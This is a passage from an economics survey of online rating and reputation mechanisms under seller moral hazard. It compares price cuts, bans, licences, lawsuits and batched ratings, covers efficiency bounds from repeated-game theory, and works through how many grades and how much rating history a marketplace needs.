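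Jurca and Faltings conclude that the licence requires no minimum margin. This is right for deterrence, but the seller must also find it worthwhile to trade. His price of 0.9w has to cover the effort and the average of 0.125 per sale that he loses to accidents, so w must be at least 1.25. The licence also ties up his money. If the platform pays no interest and he discounts the future at 5% per sale, even a licence just large enough to cover one negative rating raises the required w to 1.32, the same as under the harshest ban. The licence therefore helps sellers with thin margins only if it earns interest or is small relative to their sales.

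The licence also works without existing trust, unlike the other penalties. If buyers expect no effort and offer 0.30, a seller's business is worth at most 6, and a 4.2% chance of losing it will not make him careful, so buyers are right to expect no effort. If each negative rating destroys slightly more than 1.25 of his licence's value, effort is profitable whatever buyers expect. Buyers can then infer that he will make the effort, and bid 2.70.

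The drawbacks of a licence are that it keeps out sellers who cannot afford it and that the platform profits from negative ratings, as it does with a buy-back fee. Jurca and Faltings point out that the three penalties also affect repeat customers differently. A price cut may tempt a repeat customer to falsely leave a negative rating so that she pays less next time, while a ban may make her reluctant to report a real failure because she would lose her supplier. A licence leaves the price unchanged and gives her neither reason to misreport.

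### Going to court instead

Damages paid after a lawsuit also take money directly from the seller. Bakos and Dellarocas (2002), in *Cooperation Without Enforcement?*, compared lawsuits with ratings in a single model. The seller again chooses his effort after being paid, and the rating system cuts his price based on his last rating.

In the court version, the buyer decides after receiving the item whether to sue. Each side pays legal costs L whoever wins. The court sometimes errs, but it is more likely to award damages for a bad item than for a good one. If damages are too low, nobody sues and the seller always cheats, while damages that are too high lead buyers to sue even over good items. At levels in between, buyers sue only over bad items. The seller then makes the effort if c is less than (beta − alpha) times the sum of L and the damages he can expect to pay for a bad item.

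Even a careful seller delivers a bad item with probability alpha, and the resulting lawsuit costs the two sides 2L. Courts therefore waste 2 × alpha × L per sale. Damages are not part of the waste, because the buyer receives them and bids more in anticipation. Ratings waste alpha × c/(beta − alpha) per sale if the seller trades frequently and the top two bidders value the item about equally. Ratings are therefore cheaper when

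**L > c/[2(beta − alpha)]**.

With the alpha and beta of the running example, Bakos and Dellarocas put the dividing line at a lawsuit cost to each side of c/1.6, or 0.625, a little under a quarter of the price of a trusted sale. In a larger example, effort costs $1,000, alpha is 0.05 and beta is 1, and ratings cost less than courts once a lawsuit costs each side more than $526. Ratings work only if good quality is worth at least $1,108 to buyers. If it is worth exactly that, lawsuits costing each side more than $526 also use up the entire gain from honest trade. If it is worth $2,000, courts can still sustain the market until a lawsuit costs each side $9,000, although ratings would do so more cheaply. For the CD seller who might post nothing, the dividing line is about $4.80.

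The advantage of ratings depends on news about a merchant reaching enough buyers. Before the internet, customers mostly heard about merchants from neighbours and colleagues. A merchant who serves n separate circles in turn sells to each one only every nth time, so his discount factor within a circle is delta to the power n. Bakos and Dellarocas plot a case in which c and L are both $1,000, w is $1,500, alpha is 0.05 and beta is 0.95. Their formulas imply that ratings start to work at a discount factor of 0.82 and overtake courts at about 0.88. For a merchant whose delta is 0.99, ratings would roughly match courts with twelve separate circles and would just fail to work with twenty. If all the circles shared one public record, his discount factor would be 0.99 again. As a historical parallel, Bakos and Dellarocas cite the argument that state courts replaced reputation networks in European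 trade because passing on traders' records was costly and prone to error.

The model omits settlement before trial, which would save legal costs and strengthen the case for courts. It also omits the cost of building either system.

The journal version of *Cooperation Without Enforcement?*, published nine years later, is less favourable to ratings. Bakos and Dellarocas (2011) conclude that ratings are less efficient than litigation at inducing any given level of effort, and they reject the popular view that reputation is a nearly costless way to discipline sellers.

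The 2002 model suggests a reason for the change. In the running example, a bad item must cost the seller 1.25. With ratings, the whole 1.25 is wasted through later carelessness. If a lawsuit costs each side 0.40, the seller can lose 0.40 in legal costs and 0.85 in damages, and only the two sides' legal costs, 0.80, are wasted. If each side's legal cost is L, a buyer sues only if she expects damages of at least L, so a lawsuit always costs the seller at least 2L. The waste therefore never exceeds the penalty, whereas with ratings the two are equal. When L is above 0.625, even the smallest lawsuit worth bringing costs the seller more than 1.25. In a model with only two effort levels, the extra punishment achieves nothing, and ratings waste less. If the seller can choose among many levels of effort, the extra punishment produces extra care, and a comparison at equal effort favours the courts.

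In *Reputation and Litigation*, Baker and Choi (2018) identify a related advantage of legal penalties over reputational ones. Raising damages brings some additional costly lawsuits, but it also makes the seller pay more in lawsuits that buyers would have brought anyway. Harsher reputational penalties lack this second effect.

Bakos and Dellarocas (2011) argue that ratings are worth adding where courts give sellers too little reason to make the effort, because lawsuits cost too much, damages are too low or judges are often mistaken. Sales of cheap goods to strangers abroad are a good example. Ratings may also be worth adding where sellers differ in hidden ways that a record can reveal. Where courts already work, adding ratings increases effort further, and Bakos and Dellarocas warn that damages may then need adjusting so that sellers do not spend more on care than it is worth.

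## How close to full efficiency can such a mechanism come?

If the seller in the running example could bind himself to make the effort in every sale, he would earn 1.70 per sale and his business would be worth 34, which is the first best. With either price cuts or bans, the business is worth 31.5, because each penalty costs an honest seller an average of 0.125 per sale. Dellarocas proves that 31.5 is the maximum when buyers see each rating as it comes in, no matter how the ratings are displayed or acted on.

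### The price of accidents

A negative must cost the seller c/(beta − alpha) to deter cheating. An honest seller still receives one with probability alpha, so he loses an average of alpha × c/(beta − alpha) per sale. In the example, this loss is 0.125, which leaves him 92.6% of the first best. The CD seller who might send nothing loses 57 cents of a $3.23 profit, which leaves him about 82%.

The loss can also be written as c/(beta/alpha − 1), so apart from c it depends only on how many times more likely a bad item is after low effort than after high effort. Here it is nine times more likely, so the loss is an eighth of c. Preventing accidents would therefore reduce the loss more than catching more cheats. If better packaging halved alpha to 0.05, the loss would fall to 0.059. If buyers instead noticed every case of low effort, raising beta to 1, it would fall only to 0.111.

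### Why no equilibrium does better

The proof uses a general method from Fudenberg and Levine (1994), *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, for calculating the most that very patient players can earn when some of the people they deal with appear only once and nobody sees their actions directly. The method covers perfect public equilibria, in which everybody acts only on public information (here, past ratings and bids) and nobody gains by deviating after any public history.

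The trick is to study one sale and to reduce everything after it to two numbers. Let V be the value of the seller's business in the best equilibrium. Let G be its value from the next sale onwards if the buyer leaves a good rating, and B its value if she leaves a bad one. Let price(s), which rises in a straight line with s, be what bidders offer when they expect effort with probability s. If the seller makes any effort at all, the problem is to choose s, G and B so that V is as large as possible, subject to these constraints:

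- V = price(s) − c + delta[(1 − alpha)G + alpha × B], which is what the seller earns by making the effort.
- V ≥ price(s) + delta[(1 − beta)G + beta × B], so that cheating earns him no more.
- G ≤ V and B ≤ V, so that neither rating leads to a future better than the best equilibrium.

This is a linear programme, because the unknowns appear only in sums, each multiplied by a known number. The loss arises because G and B cannot exceed V. Whatever follows the next sale must itself be an equilibrium, and V is by definition the value of the best one.

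Comparing effort with cheating gives delta(beta − alpha)(G − B) ≥ c, the condition that a single displayed rating had to satisfy. The seller's earnings from effort can be rearranged as

V = price(s) − c + delta × G − delta × alpha × (G − B).

He therefore does best with the highest possible G and the smallest gap between G and B that still deters cheating. The highest possible G is V itself. The smallest gap costs him alpha × c/(beta − alpha) on average. Solving for V gives

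**V = [price(s) − c − alpha × c/(beta − alpha)]/(1 − delta)**.

The price is highest when s is 1, so V is (2.70 − 1 − 0.125)/0.05, or 31.5. The alternative is to give up on effort, in which case ratings need no consequences and the seller earns 0.30 per sale. This alternative is better only when w/c is below the break-even point of 1.41.

Full efficiency would require good ratings to compensate an honest seller for the bad ratings he gets by accident. A good rating would have to raise the value of his business to 34.13, but the business is worth at most 34, even when buyers trust him completely. Buyers who are certain of his effort already pay 2.70 and will not pay more, so the market can punish a seller in good standing but cannot reward him.

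The programme has no lower bound on B, which amounts to assuming that buyers can impose whatever penalty is needed. The result is therefore an upper bound on efficiency that some markets cannot reach. In the example, the price cut reaches this bound because w/c is 3, well above the required 1.64.

The ceiling does not depend on how the marketplace summarises old ratings. A display of one rating already attains it, so letting buyers read every rating the seller ever received would not raise it. Nor does the seller gain from his private memory of past effort, though such memories can matter in other games. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, the working paper that preceded the 1994 article, point out that two players who remember their own actions can coordinate in ways that outsiders cannot follow. Here,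 the single seller has nobody to coordinate with, and because bids are public, Dellarocas can use a theorem in the 1994 article to extend the ceiling to strategies that use the seller's private memory.

This loss also arises outside this example. The 1989 paper considers games in which some players stay while others pass through, and any outcome can follow any action. A player who stays does strictly worse in his best equilibrium than he would if others could see his actions, unless his best outcome gives him no temptation to cheat. That exception does not apply to the seller, who is always tempted to cheat.

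### Patience does not remove the loss

The loss per sale does not depend on delta. Raising delta from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the first best from 34 to 170 and the ceiling from 31.5 to 157.5, so the ceiling is still 92.6% of the first best. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, give a short proof of the general point. If a set of future payoffs keeps a player honest at one discount factor, rescaling the distances between those payoffs and his current payoff keeps him honest at any other discount factor, with the same average payoff per period.

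A more patient seller will stay honest for a smaller margin, but he has accidents just as often, and each one must still cost him 1.25 in present value.

Delta can also approach 1 because the players observe one another more and more often, which may change how much each observation reveals. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005) studies this case with one long-lived player and a series of short-lived ones, and gives a criterion for when an efficient equilibrium exists. This case matters more for a service that runs continuously than for a seller who ships parcels, because shipping more parcels each day does not change alpha or beta for any one parcel.

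### Why two lasting traders can avoid it

Roughly stated, the folk theorem is that players who interact indefinitely and are patient enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than he could guarantee himself alone. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a version for players who see only noisy public evidence of what the others did. Noise alone therefore does not explain the loss that remains even when the seller is patient.

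Suppose two dealers sell to each other every week, with the same costs and accident rates as in the example, and both can verify the quality of every item. Whenever either dealer sends a bad item, he takes 1.32 off his next invoice. Each has as much to lose by cheating as before. If both are honest, each pays an average of 0.13 a week for his own accidents and receives the same for the other's, so neither loses anything on average. What a dealer receives depends on the other's care and not on his own, so it does not weaken his incentive to make the effort.

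With two long-run players, the linear programme limits a weighted sum of their future payoffs. One seller's future payoff can rise as long as the other's falls, so a penalty can move value between them without destroying any.

The online seller has no such partner, because a buyer who received a bad disc will not be there next week to collect a discount. The seller cannot give the discount to the next buyer either, because competing bidders offer less only when they expect less effort. The penalty therefore has to destroy value.

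Even long-lived players need evidence that shows whom to punish. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's central condition is that no two players' deviations produce the same pattern of public outcomes. The dealers meet this condition because each item comes from a known sender.

A cartel may not meet the condition. Green and Porter (1984) analyse an early example in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, an extra ton lowers the price by the same amount whichever firm produces it, so the firms cannot tell from a low price which of them overproduced, or whether any did. After a low price, all the firms therefore produce at the competitive rate for a fixed time, then go back to restricting output.

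In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and the members know that every price war follows a fall in demand. They fight anyway, because excusing a low price would invite cheating. Economists say that such punishments occur on the equilibrium path, meaning that they happen even when everybody behaves as agreed. A threat that works perfectly is never carried out, so it reduces nobody's profits, but the threats facing Green and Porter's firms and Dellarocas's sellers have to be carried out from time to time.

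### How large the loss might be on eBay

The first best is (1 − alpha)w − c per sale, so the share of it that the seller loses is

[alpha/(beta − alpha)]/[(1 − alpha)w/c − 1].

With the values Dellarocas suggests for eBay (alpha = 0.01, beta = 0.99), the loss is about 1% of c per sale. A seller gets more than 95% of the first best when w/c exceeds 1.22, and more than 99% when it exceeds 2.04.

When margins are thin, the seller gets a smaller share of the first best, because he loses the same 1% of c out of a much smaller profit. That share is about 89% at a w/c of 1.10 and about two thirds just above 1.04, the lowest margin at which the price cut works for a frequent seller.

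The figures also depend heavily on alpha, which Dellarocas justified by argument rather than measurement. If honest sellers disappointed 5% of buyers and cheats satisfied 5%, a seller would need a w/c of 2.22, rather than 1.22, to reach 95%. A 5% rate is plausible for second-hand goods, where buyers and sellers can honestly disagree about what "good condition" means. For a new, sealed product sent by reliable post, 1% seems reasonable.

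### Rating sales in batches

Dellarocas's working paper leaves open whether mechanisms built on other ideas could exceed the ceiling. In *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, Dellarocas (2006) proposes one in which the marketplace collects ratings but updates the public profile only after every k sales, with a summary of the latest k ratings. If the seller's margin is high enough, this can produce more effort than publishing each rating immediately.

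The simplest case, k = 2, shows where the gain comes from. Suppose buyers punish the seller only if both ratings in a pair are negative. An honest seller gets two negatives with probability alpha², which is 1%. If he cheats in one of the two sales, the probability is alpha × beta, or 9%. Ignoring the slight discounting between the two sales, the penalty P deters cheating once when alpha(beta − alpha)P ≥ c, so P must be at least 12.5. A penalty of that size also deters cheating in both sales, which would save the seller 2 but give him an 81% chance of losing 12.5.

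The honest seller incurs this penalty after one pair in a hundred, which costs him an average of 0.125 per pair, or 0.0625 per sale. That is half of what he loses when buyers see every rating, and he now gets 96.3% of the first best. He loses less because the same penalty deters cheating on either item in a pair, and an honest seller seldom triggers it.

Batching does not help under every rule. Suppose buyers punished the seller for any negative in the pair.

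| Rule for a pair of sales | Chance of penalty if honest | If he cheats once | If he cheats twice | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Honest seller's loss per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish if both ratings are negative | 1% | 9% | 81% | 12.5 | 0.0625 |
| Punish if either rating is negative | 19% | 91% | 99% | 2.5 | 0.24 |

Punishing a seller if either of two sales gets a negative rating nearly doubles the loss compared with publishing every rating. A seller who has cheated in one sale will almost certainly incur the penalty, so he may as well cheat in the other. To prevent that, the penalty must be 2.5, twice the usual 1.25, and honest sellers incur it in almost one pair of sales in five.

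The better rule needs a penalty ten times the usual size. With delta at 0.95, buyers could impose it by expecting no effort, and paying 0.30, for about fourteen sales in a row. Extending the rule to batches of three sales, with the penalty imposed only if all three end in negatives, would cut the loss to 0.042 per sale but require a penalty of about 125. Buyers could not impose that penalty with delta at 0.95, because the whole business is worth only about 33. With delta at 0.99 they could, because the business is worth about 166. Patience reduces the loss here because a more valuable business can support a larger penalty and therefore a longer batch.

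The calculation also assumes that the seller does not know the first rating when he handles the second sale. If he knew that it was positive, which happens nine times in ten, he could cheat on the second item without risk. To keep him honest in both sales, buyers would have to penalize him 1.25 for each negative rating, the same penalty as before, with the same loss of 0.125 per sale.

In the abstract, Dellarocas describes withholding ratings from the public profile and does not mention whether the seller can see them in the meantime. A marketplace could hide them from the seller too, but it could not stop a disappointed buyer from complaining to him directly. The two-sale saving seems most plausible where buyers rarely contact the seller.

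Delay also lets a dishonest seller cheat more buyers before anyone finds out, as a summary by the Robert H. Smith School of Business emphasises. The best interval balances this risk against the unfair punishments that come from judging single ratings, and according to the summary it is longer than one sale in several realistic settings. Even a short delay helps a seller who means to disappear, since he can sell every item in the batch at the trusted price.

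### Fees and rewards that depend on the rating

The ceiling also assumes that a rating affects the seller only through what later buyers do. A marketplace that handles payments can instead charge or reward sellers directly based on their ratings, as Dellarocas proposed in a separate 2003 paper.

Suppose the marketplace charges the seller 1.125 for each sale and pays him 1.25 if the buyer's rating is positive. An honest seller gets the reward nine times in ten, so on average he recovers the fee and earns the full 1.70. A seller who cheats gets the reward one time in ten, or 0.125 on average, so he loses exactly the 1 that he saved on effort. A slightly larger reward and fee would make honesty strictly better. The scheme doesn't depend on future sales, so it also works for someone who will sell only once.

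The marketplace takes the place of the second dealer, since it can take money from an unlucky seller without wasting it. Jurca and Faltings's licence, which negative ratings use up, differs only in that the platform keeps the 0.125 per sale that honest sellers lose. If the platform returned that money through lower charges, honest sellers would reach the first best.

Misjudging c also does less harm here than under a price cut. If the marketplace raised the reward to 2 and the fee to 1.80, an honest seller would still break even on average, while a cheat would lose 1.60 to save 1. An unnecessarily harsh price cut costs honest sellers more after every accident.

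Because the reward is cash, a seller could invent a buyer, pay the fee of 1.125, post a positive rating and collect 1.25, making a profit of 0.125 on a sale that never took place. Setting the fee equal to the reward would remove that profit, but honest sellers would again pay 0.125 per sale.

The seller could instead promise the money to the buyer. *Contingency Pricing for Information Goods and Services Under Industrywide Performance Standard* (Bhargava and Sundaresan, 2003) studies firms that announce in advance a rebate for poor performance. Customers judge the odds from public data on past performance. In the running example, a rebate of 1.25 on a bad item would deter cheating. Bidders who expected full effort would add the average rebate to their bids and offer 2.825, so an honest seller would again keep 1.70. But a buyer who can collect 1.25 by calling an item bad has a reason to call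 every item bad. A rebate therefore suits services whose performance both sides can measure, such as the speed of a network connection, better than a disc that may skip.

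## How much detail do the ratings and the published record need?

The upper bound on the seller's payoff, 31.5 in the running example, is the same whatever the marketplace publishes about past ratings. But the number of old ratings the marketplace shows and the number of grades it offers buyers determine which sellers the mechanism can keep honest and, when sellers can cheat in several ways, how much of the first best they can reach.

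### Why a longer record adds nothing

Shoppers usually prefer a seller with three hundred reviews to one with three, because a long record averages out luck and shows how good the seller is. Under pure moral hazard, old ratings don't help shoppers judge the seller and matter only because they lower the price.

The total penalty for a negative rating is 1.32 no matter how many ratings buyers can see, so accidents cost an honest seller the same amount in every case. When buyers can see thirty ratings, each negative lowers the price by about 11 cents for as long as it stays on file. Dellarocas calls it surprising that showing a single rating works as well as showing a seller's whole history.

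A longer record requires a higher profit margin (a w/c of about 4.03 for thirty ratings, against 1.64 for one) because prices have to spread further apart. A seller with only negative ratings must receive 3.22 less than a seller with none when the record shows thirty ratings, and 1.32 less when it shows one.

Part of this increase comes from Dellarocas's rule that each new rating replaces a random old one, which he adopted so that the seller could not profit from knowing the order of his ratings. Jurca analyses a record that always drops the oldest rating and finds that knowing the order does not help the seller. Each negative rating lowers each of the next N prices by the same amount, whatever the other ratings are, so the seller faces the same choice at every sale. The marketplace has to store the ratings in order, but buyers need only the totals.

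Applied to the running example, Jurca's rule needs a smaller margin than random replacement. The table shows the minimum w/c under both rules.

| Ratings on display | Random rating dropped, delta 0.95 | Oldest dropped, delta 0.95 | Random rating dropped, delta 0.99 | Oldest dropped, delta 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| 30 | 4.03 | 3.14 | 2.04 | 1.82 |

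Under random replacement, a negative rating may leave the record after one sale or stay for a hundred. The seller discounts distant sales, so the long stays do not make up for the short ones, and each negative rating has to lower the price by more. For a seller who trades often, neither the replacement rule nor the length of the record makes much difference.

### Where the length does matter

Dellarocas's result depends on buyers responding less to each rating when the marketplace shows more of them, by exactly the amount that keeps the total penalty at 1.32. Aperjis and Johari reach a different answer in *Optimal windows for aggregating ratings in electronic marketplaces* (2010). They study marketplaces that show a seller's average rating over a fixed window of past transactions, and look for the window length that makes honesty optimal for the widest range of sellers. They find that longer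 windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful and higher-quality sellers less truthful.

The effect of patience is easy to reproduce if buyers always pay a premium only to sellers with no negative ratings on record. One negative then costs the seller the premium on as many sales as the window contains. Lengthening the window from ten sales to thirty nearly triples the present value of this loss if delta is 0.99, but raises it by only 12% if delta is 0.8, because an impatient seller hardly cares about the later sales.

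Buyers might instead pay in proportion to the average rating. A negative among thirty ratings then moves the price a thirtieth as much as it would if only one rating were displayed, but lasts thirty times as long. With delta at 0.95, the total penalty is about half as large as with one rating on display. A longer window can therefore be better or worse, depending on which fixed habit buyers have.

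The two models also differ in their objectives. Dellarocas looks for the best payoff in the best equilibrium, and his sellers are all alike, so no window can favor one kind of seller over another. Aperjis and Johari ask how many kinds of seller a window can keep honest. Their question is closer to the one a marketplace faces, but their answer depends on how buyers respond to an average. Dellarocas's answer requires buyers to recalculate their bids whenever the marketplace changes its display.

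A long record can also weaken buyers' willingness to punish. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2022), buyers see how often the seller made an effort in his last K sales, but not in which ones. By assumption, some sellers always make an effort, while the rest are strategic and can gain by cheating occasionally if buyers overlook it.

Suppose a strategic seller cheats once every K sales. A buyer who sees one lapse in his record knows that he is not the always-honest type. But she doesn't know when the lapse happened, so she estimates a chance of about 1 in K that he will cheat her. If she is willing to buy whenever the chance of effort is above 80%, one lapse in a record of four will deter her, but one lapse in a record of ten will not. With the longer record, the seller can therefore cheat every tenth buyer without losing sales.

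Pei proves that a patient seller does well however short the record is, but that buyers are sure to get nearly the best possible outcome only if K is below a cutoff. This guarantee holds in every equilibrium, while Dellarocas's result is only about the best one. Pei also assumes that effort costs the seller less when buyers trust him, while in Dellarocas's model it always costs c. Both results favour short records, but for unrelated reasons.

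### A seller with more than one way to cheat

So far the seller has either made the effort or not, and the buyer has received a good item or a bad one. Dellarocas left open what happens when there are more possibilities. Jurca studies this using the example of the CD seller, who can send nothing, a second-hand disc or a new one.

In the full version of the example, a disc that skips is still worth $2 to the buyer. The buyer reports that the disc did not arrive, that it skips or that it plays well. She has a 1% chance of ticking each wrong box. Delta is 0.9.

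| | Posts nothing | Posts a second-hand disc | Posts a new disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | $0 | $6 | $9 |
| Price if buyers expect this | $0 | $8.51 | $12.33 |
| Chance of the report "did not arrive" | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of the report "skips" | 1% | 39.4% | 5.8% |
| Chance of the report "plays well" | 1% | 58.6% | 92.2% |

A seller who could commit to posting new discs would earn $3.33 per sale, the first best. Without that commitment, the reports must remove two temptations at once to keep him honest.

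Sending a second-hand disc saves the seller $3 and raises the chance of a "skips" report by about 34 percentage points. To deter this, the report must cost him at least 3/(0.9 × 0.336), or $9.92, at the next sale. Sending nothing saves him $9 and almost guarantees a "did not arrive" report. It also spares him the occasional "skips" report, so a "did not arrive" report must cost him at least $10.91, slightly more than the saving alone would require.

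Honest sellers receive both reports by accident, which costs them an average of 71 cents per sale in present value. The best attainable payoff is therefore $2.61 per sale, or 79% of the first best. Jurca calculates this payoff with Fudenberg and Levine's method, solving the linear programme once for each action the seller might take. Posting second-hand discs would earn at most $2.39, and posting nothing would earn $0.

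Most of the loss comes from skipping discs. A second-hand disc is only about seven times as likely to skip as a new one, so a skip is weak evidence of cheating, and even new discs skip fairly often.

### Reputation as a set of states

The linear programme determines how much each report must cost the seller in future earnings, but not how the marketplace should impose that loss. In principle, the marketplace could announce the seller's expected future earnings after each sale. Jurca objects that it would have to recompute this figure every time, that rounding errors could upset the incentives, and that traders would have to trust its promises. The figures could also look perverse, since a seller who has just served a punishment may have good prospects despite a record of bad reports.

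Jurca instead defines reputation as a finite set of states. In each state, buyers expect a particular action from the seller, and each possible report moves him to a specified next state. A buyer needs to know only the seller's current state. A record that shows one good-or-bad rating has two states, and Dellarocas's record of ten ratings has eleven, one for each possible number of negatives.

Jurca wants to use as few states and rely on chance as little as possible. These aims conflict, and his three mechanisms for the CD seller balance them differently.

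The smallest published record has two states, in the market or out of it, and uses the lottery ban. The seller's business is worth $26.14, so a 38% chance of exclusion after "skips" and a 42% chance after "did not arrive" impose the required losses. He earns the full $2.61 per sale, and every seller still trading posts new discs. But an honest seller faces a 3% chance of exclusion at each sale, so he lasts about 33 sales on average.

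The version without a lottery has three states, one for each possible last report. After "plays well", the seller sends a new disc and the price is $12.33. After "skips", he sends a new disc with probability 20% and otherwise sends nothing, so the price drops to $2.41. After "did not arrive", the probability is 11% and the price is $1.42. A seller who starts in the best state earns $2.61 per sale, as before.

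The seller's payoff is the same as under the ban, but once he has a bad report he usually posts nothing, which brings another bad report. Jurca's probabilities imply that in the long run he posts a new disc in only about two thirds of sales. This hardly affects his payoff because he discounts later sales, but later buyers would do better under the ban if a new seller replaced each excluded one.

Jurca extends this mechanism to the last N reports by spreading each penalty over N sales. With three grades, a record of one report has 3 possible states, a record of two has 9, and a record of three has 27. The CD seller can use no more than three reports, because with four, a run of "did not arrive" reports would have to lower the price by $12.69, more than the full price of a trusted sale.

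### Doing without chance altogether

Both mechanisms depend on randomness, either from the marketplace or from the seller. A seller who is exactly indifferent between cheating and being careful has to cheat with the right frequency, and buyers have to believe that he will. Jurca doubts that buyers would then pay the item's average value. If they expect a seller to be careful in, say, 95% of sales, cautious buyers will bid noticeably less than that.

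So Jurca also looks for mechanisms in which the seller's action in each state is certain. For a given number of states, a computer searches for the arrangement that earns the seller the most. With five states, the best arrangement earns the CD seller $2.60 per sale, a cent less than the maximum.

| Average profit per sale from this state onwards | What the seller posts |
|---|---|
| $2.60 | a new disc |
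| $2.32 | nothing |
| $1.61 | a second-hand disc |
| $1.43 | nothing |
| $0 | nothing |

Some moves between these states look absurd. In the $2.32 state, a seller moves up to the best state if the buyer reports that nothing arrived, but drops to the worst if the buyer reports a disc that skips. Jurca calls such moves counterintuitive and also dislikes that a seller in the $2.32 state sends nothing while one in the lower $1.61 state sends a second-hand disc.

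Rewarding non-delivery makes sense as a suspension. Everyone expects the seller to send nothing for one sale, buyers pay nothing, and "did not arrive" confirms that he has completed the suspension. The reward would still be hard to explain to customers.

Jurca's figures also show how harsh the arrangement is. They are consistent only if a seller in the best state moves to the $1.61 state after a "skips" report, and does so after a one-sale suspension if the report is "did not arrive". No report moves a seller back to a better state. An honest seller thus sells new discs until his first accident, after about thirteen sales on average, and then sells second-hand discs until he is excluded. If he starts in the best state, he never enters the $2.32 state.

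Without a lottery or random effort, the designer can adjust a penalty only by choosing which state follows which report. The gap between the best state and the second-hand state must be at least 99.2 cents per sale to keep the seller from sending second-hand discs, and the computer's arrangement produces almost exactly that gap. Rules that are easier to understand would probably produce a gap further from 99.2 cents. Jurca suggests adding requirements to the search, such as that a worse report never leads to a better state and that sellers in better states make more effort. Each requirement can lower the seller's payoff, and the search is already hard to compute.

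### How many grades buyers need

Buyers could describe their purchases in far more detail than three grades allow. Jurca proves that when the seller can choose among L levels of effort, a mechanism with L + 1 grades can do as well as one with any number of grades.

The designer attaches to each grade a consequence, which can be anything from the best possible future to certain exclusion. For the seller to choose a given level of effort, he must not prefer any of the L − 1 others, and each of these adds one condition on the consequences. In a linear programme, the best solution needs no more intermediate values than there are such conditions, so at most L − 1 grades need a consequence between the two extremes. Grades with the same consequence can be merged, which leaves at most L + 1 grades, including one for each extreme.

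A patient seller needs even fewer grades. If his business is worth so much that no penalty has to exclude him for certain, the bottom grade is unnecessary and L grades are enough. With two levels of effort, as in Dellarocas's model, a good-or-bad rating is enough.

Jurca illustrates the result by letting buyers inspect a skipping disc for scratches. They find scratches on 70% of skipping second-hand discs but only 10% of skipping new ones. With inspection, there are four possible reports and the best payoff rises from $2.61 to $2.97. Only three grades are used, because a skipping disc without scratches has the same consequence as one that plays well. The payoff rises because the evidence is better. A report of scratches is nearly nineteen times as likely after a second-hand disc as after a new one, so the penalty seldom falls on honest sellers.

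The same method shows what the CD seller would earn if the marketplace merged some of these reports.

| What buyers can report | Grades | Seller's best profit per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived or did not arrive | 2 | $2.39 |
| Plays well, or anything worse | 2 | $2.56 |
| Plays well, skips or did not arrive | 3 | $2.61 |
| Missing or scratched, or anything better | 2 | $2.93 |
| Plays well, skips without scratches, skips with scratches or did not arrive | 4 | $2.97 |

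With two grades, the seller can earn from $2.39 to $2.93, depending on what the marketplace counts as negative. If buyers can report only whether the parcel arrived, nothing deters him from sending second-hand discs, which earn him at most $2.39. If they leave a negative only for a missing or scratched disc, he earns more than with the three grades that ignore scratches. This supports binary ratings more strongly than the L + 1 result does, but only for a marketplace that tells buyers exactly what counts as negative.

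Reaching the two highest payoffs also requires a severe penalty. A report of scratches must cost the seller $12.76, more than the $12.33 he gets for a trusted sale. A price cut after the last report can't cost him that much, but a ban with a probability of a little over 40% can.

Sometimes all L + 1 grades are necessary. If delta falls to 0.79, the CD seller's business is worth so little that even certain exclusion after a report of scratches does not deter him from sending second-hand discs. The marketplace must also exclude him with 34% probability after a report that a disc skips but has no scratches, while a missing parcel carries a 92% chance of exclusion. All four reports now have different consequences, and merging any two would lower his payoff.

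### Recent work on rating design

Jurca's result concerns a seller who chooses from a fixed list of actions and whom future buyers can reward or punish in any way an equilibrium allows. Recent work on rating design mostly assumes the rating itself sets the price. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2020, revised August 2026) studies a platform that observes a noisy signal of a seller's effort and decides how much of it to show buyers. Buyers then pay what they expect the product to be worth. As in pure moral hazard, nobody is trying to learn the seller's ability.

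They find that the best rating divides the possible results into ranges. Within each range, the platform either shows the exact result or gives every result the same grade. This explains why coarse grades with cut-offs are so common, but it doesn't limit the number of grades, because a range that shows exact results has as many grades as results.

In the standard case, a better result is always stronger evidence of effort, and publishing every result produces the most effort. When results are merged, buyers pay one average price for all of them, so the seller earns no more for the better ones. In Jurca's model merging can be harmless, because the size of a penalty does not depend on how much the rating reveals about the item. Buyers can respond to "negative" with any drop in price that an equilibrium supports. A few grades are therefore enough when they trigger future punishments, but they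 may be too few when buyers base their price on the information in the grade.

Showing every detail is no longer best when some bad results are poor evidence of low effort. In the CD example, a missing parcel is the worst outcome for the buyer, but it is equally likely whether the seller posted a new disc or a second-hand one. Suppose buyers paid only after seeing a grade. With separate grades for missing and skipping discs, the seller would receive $3.81 more on average for sending a new disc than for sending a second-hand one. With a single grade for both, he would receive $3.93 more, which would give him a stronger reason to send a new disc.

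Saeedi and Shourideh derive two general rules for merging grades. If effort makes both very good and very bad results more likely, as in research, the platform should give all bad results the same grade so that it does not punish people for trying. If effort makes results more consistent, as in maintenance, it should give all good results the same grade and show exactly how bad the others are. Packing and posting goods seems closer to maintenance. That favours a single grade for everything satisfactory and more detail about failures, much like Jurca's treatment of scratched discs.

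Their sellers can also spend effort on improving the rating without improving the product, for instance by paying for positive reviews. The best rating then merges results at one end of the scale, even when showing everything would otherwise be best.

*Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) studies workers whose pay depends on the market's estimate of their ability. For a single worker, it confirms that publishing all the information produces the most effort. With several workers, rating a worker only on their own output can draw more effort from that worker than publishing everyone's output. Dellarocas's sellers already face prices that depend only on their own ratings. Buyers also know each seller's ability, so they would learn nothing new by comparing sellers.

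## Would buyers and sellers really play the efficient equilibrium?

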